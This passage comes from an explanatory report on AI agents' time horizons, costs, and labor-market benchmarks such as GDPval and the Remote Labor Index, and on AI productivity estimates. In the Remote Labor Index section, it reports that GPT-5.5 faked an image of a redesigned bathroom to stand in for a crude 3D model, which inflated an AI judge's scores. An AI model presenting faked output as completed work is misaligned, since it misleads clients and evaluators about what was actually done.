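p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower *k* means the failure rate declines the longer a task runs. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. At the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than AI models on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

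The table shows the horizons that the three curves give for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Success rate | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 hours | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 6 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 98% | 27 minutes | 70 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

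The longest horizon estimate is about twice the shortest at 80% reliability and ten times the shortest at 98%. Ord reports a larger difference at 99%, where the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does.

METR's data do not show whether the logistic or the Weibull curve is right. When Hamilton compared the two on 14 AI models, each fitted seven of them better. The curves nearly coincide around 50% success, where most of the information is. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing them at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 tasks.

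A declining failure rate also doesn't prove that agents become more dependable as they work, because each curve compares short tasks with long ones rather than following a single run from start to finish. Ord pointed out that if some tasks are easier per hour than others, averaging across them makes the failure rate appear to decline even when it is constant within each task.

METR does not report 99% horizons because its task suite is too small and has too many faulty tasks. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than the 228 in all of TH1.1. Even 300 tasks would produce only about three failures at 99% success, so chance could easily double or halve the measured failure rate. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have faulty scoring or unfair instructions. If such faults made 2% of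 the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says that makes them harder to design and time. Most of the 98% horizons in the table fall between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty. A slight change in the required success rate could therefore move the true horizon from half an hour to a few minutes.

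The choice of curve matters less for forecasting than for deciding what to delegate today. If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours and horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months, the 98% horizon would reach 40 hours after about 18 months under a constant failure rate, 23 months on the logistic curve and 31 months under a declining failure rate. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow much like the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. But the 80% horizon inferred from OpenAI's records of delegated work may have grown much more slowly than the 50% horizon.

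### What agents cost to run

The $20 running cost in the example may be too low for longer tasks. Developers have improved agents partly by letting them generate much more text, which costs more. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the number of hours a person would take to do that task. If the cost of a task rises in proportion to its length, the hourly cost stays the same.

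Ord estimated hourly costs from a chart in METR's GPT-5 evaluation that showed how each model's horizon grew with spending. Human workers cost about $120 an hour. Agents at their most economical cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3. But the hourly cost rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend, though he warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

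Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. Critics of Ord's method point out that it divides the spending limit per task by the 50% horizon, and the limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks that affect the fitted curve. For GPT-5, this roughly means dividing the price of a four-hour task by a 1.6-hour horizon. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method would require a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of that length.

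In the same data, a typical successful run near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would. This share showed no upward trend across successive leading models, which contradicts the claim that costs are rising faster than human wages. When the critics counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months. Successful runs may be unusually cheap for their length, so 3% may be too low as an average for all attempts. When the critics included failures, some reasoning models cost noticeably more, but there was still no upward trend.

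For ordinary programming tasks, checking usually costs more than running the agent. At 3% of the human cost, running the agent on the four-hour task costs $12, while half an hour of checking costs $50. Making the agent free would save only another $12.

Ord's concern is better supported for work where results keep improving as someone spends more. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated from their answers that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. It then measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a person would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

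After spending more than $10,000 on agents, METR estimated expenditure horizons of between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make improvements, but these came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR tested the programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their returns diminished faster than people's. Experiments on rented processors made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only the price of the model's text would have missed most of c. METR thinks a better setup could cut this cost considerably without greatly changing the expenditure horizons.

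An employer should stop paying for an agent well before it reaches its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $1,000, when a person would have charged $2,500, and then only another 0.2% for the next $2,000. The employer saved $1,500 on the first improvement, but the two together would have cost $3,000 in human labor, the same as the agent, so the total saving is zero. METR suggests measuring the agent's value by the largest saving at any level of spending, which is at least $1,500 here, although this is harder to estimate than the expenditure horizon.

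### Wages replaced and value created

All these savings are measured against the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work, which can be very different from what the work is worth. An accountant who spends ten minutes finding a misplaced decimal point in a bid may save the firm millions of dollars, yet that work costs less than $20 to replace. An analyst may spend a month on a report that nobody reads, and replacing that work costs many thousands of dollars.

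Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage in the occupation. This is the right basis for calculating savings on a task that an employer would pay a person to do anyway. If the accountant's firm would have checked the bid anyway, an agent that checks it equally well saves ten minutes of wages and does not create millions in new value. If nobody would have checked it, the agent's contribution is the loss it prevents.

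Cheap AI labor can also make it worthwhile to do tasks that nobody paid for before. A company might check every invoice instead of a sample, or translate an old manual for a handful of customers. Suppose such a task is worth V to the company, and V is less than T·w, so hiring a person would lose money. The company abandons the task if the agent fails, so its expected gain from using the agent is p·V − c − v·w.

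If the four-hour task is worth $100 to the company, an agent that succeeds half the time produces an average of $50 of value per attempt. Subtracting the $20 running cost leaves $30, enough to pay a person $100 an hour for 18 minutes of checking. The company gains nearly $30 per attempt if an automatic check costs almost nothing, but loses $20 if a person has to check for half an hour. New uses of this kind will therefore probably appear first where a computer can do the checking, or where an occasional error is harmless. Pricing the completed task at a person's wages would value it at $400, four times what it is worth to the company.

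### What a longer horizon adds

A time horizon helps estimate only one part of these calculations, the probability of success on a task of a given length. That probability can be used to set an upper limit on the expected saving in wages. At $100 an hour, an agent that succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks can save at most $2,000 per assigned task on average, or $4,000 if the employer can tell in advance which tasks it will complete and assigns only those. The horizon doesn't measure how much of that saving is left after checking, or the damage from missed errors.

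How much a longer horizon is worth depends heavily on the employer's tasks. On the logistic curve with a β of 0.6, doubling the horizon from 40 to 80 hours raises the success rate on 40-hour tasks from 50% to 65%, which saves about $580 more in wages per task. On one-hour tasks, the success rate rises from 96% to 98%, which saves less than $2 more per task. But if nobody checks those one-hour tasks and each failure does $2,500 of damage, the same improvement prevents more than $40 of expected damage per task.

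These figures assume that checking and repair take as long as before. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions would fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take longer. Doubling the horizon therefore does not double the amount of work an employer can automate.

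## Benchmarks that sample or price paid work

Whether a longer time horizon saves an employer money depends on the employer's mix of tasks, what people charge for them, and how good the result has to be. Some benchmarks take this information from the labor market. Their designers collect paid work, record or estimate its price, and judge whether an agent's version is good enough. The best known are SWE-Lancer and GDPval, both from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, put the top score in February 2026 at 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

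### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer contains more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, with total payments of over $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, describes two kinds of job in the test, coding and management. In the coding jobs, which range from small bug fixes to new features worth up to $32,000, an agent must change the software to pass end-to-end tests, which run the whole program much as a user would. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. In the management jobs, the agent picks one of several proposals for solving a problem and succeeds if the original hiring manager chose the same one. An agent earns the price of every job it gets right.

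In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, and earned about $403,000. It would have earned less as a freelancer, because part of the sum is for choosing among solutions that people had already worked out. The benchmark also grades code with automatic tests, and METR later found that maintainers reject much of the code that passes such tests. Models have since improved so much at programming that these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

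### GDPval

GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose about five occupations with the highest total wages, from those in which a language model classified at least 60% of the tasks as digital. People in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a finished version by a professional. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field investigators' reports into a report on an insurance claim.

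Half of the 220 tasks OpenAI has made public are worth $175 or less when priced at median wages. These prices don't affect the main score, which counts every task equally. Because the public set has five tasks for each occupation, a small occupation counts as much as a large one.

Other professionals in the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and rank two or more unlabeled versions, which takes over an hour per comparison. The grading is not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognizable style and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

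In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders preferring its work or calling a tie in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Some of the tasks have become easier since professionals wrote them. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% ask about a period that was then in the future, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

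EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not published a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement of the model features other tests of computer work, such as Agents' Last Exam.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from 358 Upwork freelancers, for $41 each on average, and added some projects from elsewhere. After discarding more than half of the samples, they had 240 projects, each with a brief, input files and the professional's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 29 hours and about $600, because a few projects cost thousands of dollars. One of the longest projects, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, took 60 hours.

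Three evaluators compare the agent's product with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They agreed 94% of the time in the first round, when nearly all the agents' work was plainly inadequate. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

The best agent in that round, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Its share was lower when weighted by price, at $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Weighting by price also moved GPT-5 ahead of Grok 4, because GPT-5 earned $1,180 from about four projects while Grok 4 earned $858 from about five.

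By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase came from a better setup. The first agents had one hour per project, little relevant software, and, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a spending limit of $30. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Leading models have improved since July, so the best possible score is probably higher now.

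Even with a 15.8% success rate, an agent might not save a client money. If Fable 5 succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, trying it on every project would save about $95 in freelance fees per attempt. That is less than the $150 spending limit for each attempt, though many attempts cost less than the limit. On a project at the median price, the expected saving would be only $32, before subtracting the cost of checking the work.

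The RLI's own measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, is more generous. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if a client always uses the cheapest worker who can do the job, human or AI. The formula leaves out the cost of failed AI attempts and of checking the work, so it gives the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects the agent will get right.

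### Newer tests

APEX-Agents, a newer benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts wrote the tasks, and each comes with a large set of files, many of which belong to unrelated clients or projects. An AI model grades each answer against a list of facts it should contain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30%.

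In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis introduced a benchmark called GDPx. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where advanced models return many times their cost, so a test of leading models should cover those fields, whatever the size of the industry. The benchmark includes chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the benchmark's 206 tasks by late November.

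Selecting fields this way suits an investor who wants to know where the next model will sell, but it would mislead a labor ministry, which has to consider insurance clerks and government staff whether or not they are a good market for the most expensive models. GDPval is closer to what a ministry needs, though still far from a sample of the whole economy. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, it covers 47.8% of all work activities, more than any other agent benchmark in the comparison.

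### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares three of these tests as they stood in February 2026, based mostly on Brand and Burnham's review.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Written answers | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
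| Standard | Expert prefers it or calls a tie | AI model checks a list of facts | Evaluators think a client would accept it |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length alone cannot explain this pattern. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower top score than GDPval. Within the RLI, agents do no worse on long projects than on short ones.

Scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents differ partly because of the information agents are given. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval's requests to be less than half as long, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In APEX-Agents, the context is there, but an agent has to find it among irrelevant files. The APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, which would lower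 scores even without the irrelevant files. Missing or hard-to-find information can't explain the low scores on the RLI, where agents get a complete brief and little else.

GDPval and RLI also have different standards of acceptance, but GDPval's is not especially lenient. An output that a professional could use still loses if the human version is better. Of the experts' ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs, about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the rest ranged from usable to better than the human version. Counting the rest as successes would raise GPT-5's GDPval score from 39% to about 82%, while the same model completed 1.7% of RLI projects. Applying a standard of "good enough to use" to both tests could therefore widen the gap between them.

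The RLI's requirement that the whole project be acceptable lowers scores a great deal. The earbuds project has six parts, and a client who ordered five animations would not accept four. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of getting each part right, it would get all six right only 26% of the time.

The most important difference is probably the kind of work. Most RLI projects have to look or sound professional, and the benchmark's designers chose them partly because a reviewer can judge them by eye or ear. In the first round, 46% of the agents' products were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts. Scores would probably be much higher on a version of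 the RLI with only reports and charts, and lower on a version of GDPval with animation and 3D modeling. Neither 74% nor 4% is an estimate of the share of paid work that AI can do.

RLI scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its average score for four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its actual 3D model was crude, but a judge would have to open the file in the right software to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but it is much less useful for estimating how much work they can do. Its errors were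 largest for the newest models.

### Price, length and success

OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a SWE-Lancer job and a model's chance of completing it. If more expensive jobs had been harder for AI, prices would have shown roughly which work agents will take over next. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why there is no correlation. He expected price to be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, and time predicts success well on METR's own software tasks.

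One possible reason is that price is a poor measure of hours. A client usually sets the price before anyone knows how long the job will take, and may pay more because the fault is urgent or the company is rich. This would weaken the correlation, but price would have to be a very poor measure of hours to erase it. With a β of 0.6, a job that takes four times as long has less than a third of the odds of success, and that difference should be easy to see among 1,400 jobs.

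The management jobs may have hidden part of the relationship. The price of each job is for doing the coding work, so choosing the best proposal for a $10,000 feature is not necessarily harder than choosing one for a $500 repair. If OpenAI's comparison included these jobs, a large share of the data would show no effect of price, even if price mattered a great deal for coding.

Freelancers may also charge for work that is easy for agents. A freelancer may spend most of a day reading unfamiliar code to find the cause of a bug, then fix it in ten minutes. An agent can read the same code in a few minutes, so the job would be expensive but not hard for the agent.

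The RLI's results suggest the problem goes beyond SWE-Lancer. The RLI's freelancers reported both their hours and their prices, which correlate well. Yet the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Mixing such different work can hide an effect of length within each field. For example, an agent might complete 40% of 20-hour illustrations and 20% of 40-hour ones, but no three-hour transcriptions. Its success would fall with length among the illustrations, but across all projects it would do worse on the three-hour ones than on the 40-hour ones. This explanation fits the RLI better than SWE-Lancer, where all the jobs involve software.

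In GDPval, by contrast, win rates are highest on tasks of up to two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. But Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 worker ratings of AI output on over 3,000 text-based job tasks, and found that AI was improving gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden surges on a few. This would be expected if length had only a weak effect on success, because tasks of all lengths would then improve together. If the effect were strong, a growing horizon would quickly turn tasks of a certain length from mostly failures into mostly successes.

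Timing programmers on a sample of SWE-Lancer's coding jobs would help explain why prices did not predict models' success. If measured hours did predict it, the problem would be that prices are a poor proxy for how long the jobs take. If hours did not predict it either, time horizons would be less reliable for paid software work than METR's results suggest.

### Epoch's criticism

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has failed as an early sign of automation. Soon after its release, models reached parity with industry experts, meaning that graders preferred the models' work or called a tie at least half the time, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch's explanation is that benchmarks in general are limited to tidy tasks with clear end points, because researchers want to run them quickly and often, and that success on such tasks does not carry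 over to real jobs.

The timing weakens this argument. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and Epoch published its criticism in February 2026. An early sign should come before the effects, and two months is too short to show that they will not follow. Patwardhan and colleagues had already noted that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. GDPval also relies on experts who spend over an hour on each comparison, rather than on quick automatic scoring.

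Epoch's argument about what the tasks leave out is stronger. OpenAI itself says that GDPval has no back-and-forth with a client, no proprietary software, and little that depends on knowledge a worker has picked up on the job. The drop in GPT-5's performance with shorter requests is direct evidence that such omissions matter, and that evidence doesn't depend on how fast companies adopt AI.

As an alternative, Epoch proposes that people in many professions test AI on their own work. A lawyer or economist would pick three tasks she does regularly and spend perhaps an hour getting current models to do them. She would note where they fail, forecast when they will succeed, and repeat the test with new models. The standard is whether she would use the result. Hong reports that no model met that standard in Epoch's latest trial on its own staff's work, even though some were far stronger than the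 one that reached parity on GDPval.

This method captures much of the context that GDPval leaves out, but lacks most of what makes a benchmark useful for comparison. Three tasks are a very small sample, and the lawyer judging them knows which work came from AI and may not want to conclude that a machine can replace her. Failures recorded by different lawyers also can't be added together unless the lawyers use the same rules. The trials would be most useful alongside GDPval. If models did well on GDPval's legal tasks but nearly every lawyer in the trials rejected their work, a policymaker would know not to treat the GDPval score as a forecast for law firms.

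### What a policymaker can learn from prices and from hours

A priced score is a better guide than a time horizon to which workers AI might affect. GDPval reports results by occupation, and the RLI's projects fall into 23 categories of freelance work. A 40-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't help a minister judge whether illustrators or accountants should expect competition. No meaningful horizon can be calculated on the RLI, because if an agent succeeds on about 16% of projects whatever their length, there is no length at which its success rate is 50%.

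Dollar totals need more careful interpretation than percentages. A single $32,000 feature in SWE-Lancer counts as much as 64 jobs at $500, so a model's earnings can depend heavily on a few results. The prices are also what people charged before agents could do the work. They measure replacement cost rather than value, and they would fall if agents became good enough to compete.

Time horizons are easier to extrapolate than RLI scores, at least for software, because they have followed a steady exponential trend for years on a scale with no upper limit. The RLI's top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 50% in the spring of 2028. If the odds of success instead keep growing by the same factor each month, it will reach 50% around February 2027. The scores alone don't show which assumption is right,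 and neither projection accounts for the improved setup.

Prices and wages are of little use for measuring dangerous abilities. Clients don't post jobs on Upwork for breaking into a power company's network, so a benchmark built from priced projects would miss that ability however many projects it included. Researchers can still time experts on such an attack in a simulated network, as AISI does with its cybersecurity tasks.

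## From completed tasks to productivity and jobs

Savings on single tasks become a gain for a whole economy only when someone adds them up. Economists usually do this with a short formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If 10% of firms' costs go to tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper, the firms can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources. Multiplying the two percentages follows from Hulten's theorem and works best when the savings are small.

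*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates AI's effect on US productivity by multiplying the share of work affected by the average cost saving. It starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early chatbots suggested a 27% saving on labor. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of those tasks, so the saving is about 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Including the effect of extra investment, Acemoglu expected GDP to rise by about 1%, or 0.1 percentage points a year.

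His inputs describe the AI of 2023, when the best models had time horizons of a few minutes. Using the same theorem and records from late 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, about 18 times his estimate. The estimates differ so much because they use different values for the formula's two inputs, and the result is only as accurate as those inputs.

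### Where a time horizon could enter

A time horizon could help estimate both numbers, because an agent's chance of success helps determine which tasks are worth delegating and how much delegating them saves. An economist could group all paid tasks by length, calculate the expected saving for each group, and weight it by the group's share of costs.

The share of work that agents could complete depends heavily on the weights. Suppose one firm spends 80% of its wages on one-hour tasks and 20% on 40-hour tasks, another firm does the reverse, and the leading horizon rises from five hours to 40. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the share rises from 67% to 87% at the first firm, a gain of 20 percentage points, and from 27% to 59% at the second, a gain of 32 points.

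No official source gives this distribution of task lengths for an economy. The US government's occupational database, O*NET, lists the tasks in each occupation and asks workers how often they do them, but researchers have to estimate the hours. The boundaries of a task are also unclear. As Anthropic points out, "debugging" in O*NET can mean fixing a small error or reworking a whole program. A week of debugging could therefore be one 40-hour task or eighty half-hour ones, and predictions based on the time horizon would be very different for the two.

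### Success rates in everyday use

Anthropic tries to fill part of this gap with its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million exchanges from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. Claude matched them to O*NET tasks and answered questions about each one, including how long a skilled person would need without AI, how long the work took with AI, and whether Claude succeeded.

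Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's answers with human judgments on a small set of transcripts and described the answers as "directionally accurate". Claude's time estimates also correlate with the actual times on software tasks. But Claude was judging its own work from the transcript alone, so it would probably count some answers as successes even though the user later discarded them.

The average Claude.ai task would have taken a person 3.1 hours without AI and took about 15 minutes with it. API tasks were shorter, averaging 1.7 hours without AI and five minutes with it. Claude succeeded on 67% of the Claude.ai tasks and 49% of the API tasks.

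Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. On the API, they dropped from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and a straight line through the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the decline was so gradual that Anthropic had to extrapolate the line to about 19 hours to reach 50%. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of the time, was about two hours.

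These numbers measure something different from time horizons, because Claude.ai users can correct Claude along the way and break a long task into pieces. The 19 hours describe a person and an AI working together. People also choose what to bring to Claude, which can bias the success rates, just as delegation choices can in OpenAI's records. Anthropic calls its measure an "effective" horizon because it reflects both the model's ability and its users' behavior.

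The slow decline is also a problem for using METR's curve in the formula. If the short API tasks take about half an hour and the long ones about six hours, a drop from 60% to 45% implies a slope of roughly 0.17, far below the 0.6 of METR's suite and even below Kwa and Cheng's cutoff of 0.25. The slope is probably this low partly because Anthropic averaged the results for each O*NET task, which mixes easy and hard versions of the same work. Selection by users would flatten it further. Task length only weakly predicted success in everyday use, so a change of a few percentage points in the success rate would move the 3.5-hour figure by an hour or more.

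The newest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), focuses on other questions, such as what people produce with Claude and what they expect from it. It also documents a change in how people delegate. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produces one from a single human prompt. The success rates from November 2025 come from a period when people did more of the steering, and from models that are now more than a year old.

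### Anthropic's productivity estimate

Anthropic first estimated AI's effect on productivity from 100,000 Claude.ai conversations in 2025. It compared the time each task took with and without AI, then added up the speedups, weighting each by the task's share of wages. The result was a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, assuming the whole gain arrives over ten years. The January edition repeated the calculation with larger samples and got 1.8 again for both Claude.ai and the API.

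The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic chose its cutoff for rare tasks to reproduce the earlier result. It counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. A cutoff makes sense, since a handful of conversations can't show that most people who do a task have sped it up, but lowering it to 15 would have raised the estimate to about five points a year, almost three times as high.

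The estimate of 1.8 points also assumes that Claude always succeeds. To allow for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving, measured in logarithms, by Claude's success rate on that task. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. According to Anthropic, an extra point a year for a decade would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

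This is a generous way to count failures. Suppose AI cuts a ten-hour task to one hour and succeeds 60% of the time. By Anthropic's method, the task takes two and a half hours on average. If a person has to redo every failed task from the beginning, as in the earlier calculation for a single delegated task, the average is five hours, not counting time spent checking. Anthropic argues that people may use AI only for the parts of a task it does well, in which case a 60% success rate means something closer to completing 60% of the parts. That is plausible for someone who works alongside Claude all day, but less so for a company that sends thousands of documents through the API and discovers the failures afterward.

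### Tasks that depend on one another

A larger problem is that the simple sum treats every task as separate. Suppose a consultant spends 20 hours a week writing reports and 20 hours meeting clients, and AI cuts the writing to two hours. If each report still needs the same meetings, her old weekly output now takes 22 hours, so she can produce about 1.8 times as much. Even if AI did the writing instantly, she could produce at most twice as much. A model with a far longer horizon, able to write any report without help, would therefore add little to the gain she already has.

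Economists describe this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With an elasticity of 1, Anthropic's formula makes the consultant 3.2 times as productive, which would require extra reports to replace some of the meetings. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives 1.8, the same result as counting her hours. Anthropic applied a range of elasticities to the tasks within each occupation.

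| Estimate | Added labor productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 (GDP growth) | About 0.1 |
| Anthropic, elasticity 1, no failures | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, elasticity 1, with failures | 1.0–1.2 |
| Anthropic, elasticity 0.5, no failures | 0.7–0.9 |
| Anthropic, elasticity 0.5, with failures | 0.6–0.8 |
| Anthropic, elasticity 1.5, no failures | 2.2–2.6 |

Failures matter much less when tasks depend on one another. They lower the estimate by a third or more at an elasticity of 1, but by only about 0.1 points at 0.5. This is because once the consultant's writing takes two hours instead of 20, making it somewhat slower or faster hardly changes her week. Higher reliability and longer horizons are worth much more when they let AI take over tasks that people still do by hand than when they improve work that AI has already sped up.

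Which tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how many. Anthropic calculated the share of each occupation's working day that Claude could complete successfully. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but they rank near the top because one of the two, typing in data from documents, fills most of their day. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes most of their time. Even a high share does not prove that AI replaces anyone's work. A teacher who uses Claude to prepare a lecture, for example, still spends as long giving it.

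Anthropic cites an argument by the economists Gans and Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, at least until AI can do the whole job, because the bottleneck tasks that remain become more valuable. If the consultant's clients want more advice and only she can hold the meetings, her time becomes worth more.

### Human attention and slow reorganization

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who probably use agents as intensively as any workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. This counts running time, so it doesn't mean the agents did six times as much work. Code produced, sales closed and contracts processed per employee all increased, and the same people's output rose as they adopted new tools.

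Human attention then became the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. If that share is typical, infinitely fast agents would shorten a session by only a fifth. Employees can avoid some of the waiting by running several agents at once, but then they have more output to read. Even for nontechnical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take about half the working week. Employees spent 22% of sessions managing agents, up from 10%, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

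Most companies are at a much earlier stage. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that their most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles and workplaces. This takes time. A company that wants agents to approve invoices has to write down rules that its clerks follow from memory, give the agents access to its records, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

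AI appears to be spreading faster than older technologies. Past technologies took about 50 years to spread fully across the United States, whereas Anthropic estimates that Claude use per person could even out between states in two to five years. However, it based this estimate on three months of change, and a state could reach the national average in Claude use per person long before its companies reorganized any work around it.

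### Ho and Todd on long horizons

Soon after METR published its first results, researchers disagreed about what longer horizons would do to the economy. In May 2025, Ho asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had not automated more work if it could already do hour-long tasks. For example, billions of people still write emails, though most emails take less than an hour to write.

The first of Ho's three reasons was that horizons apply only to the field in which researchers measured them. He cited Tamay Besiroglu's observation that a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do hardly any office work. By some measures, only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is a small part of that. Ho's second reason was reliability, since many real tasks need success rates of 95% or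 more.

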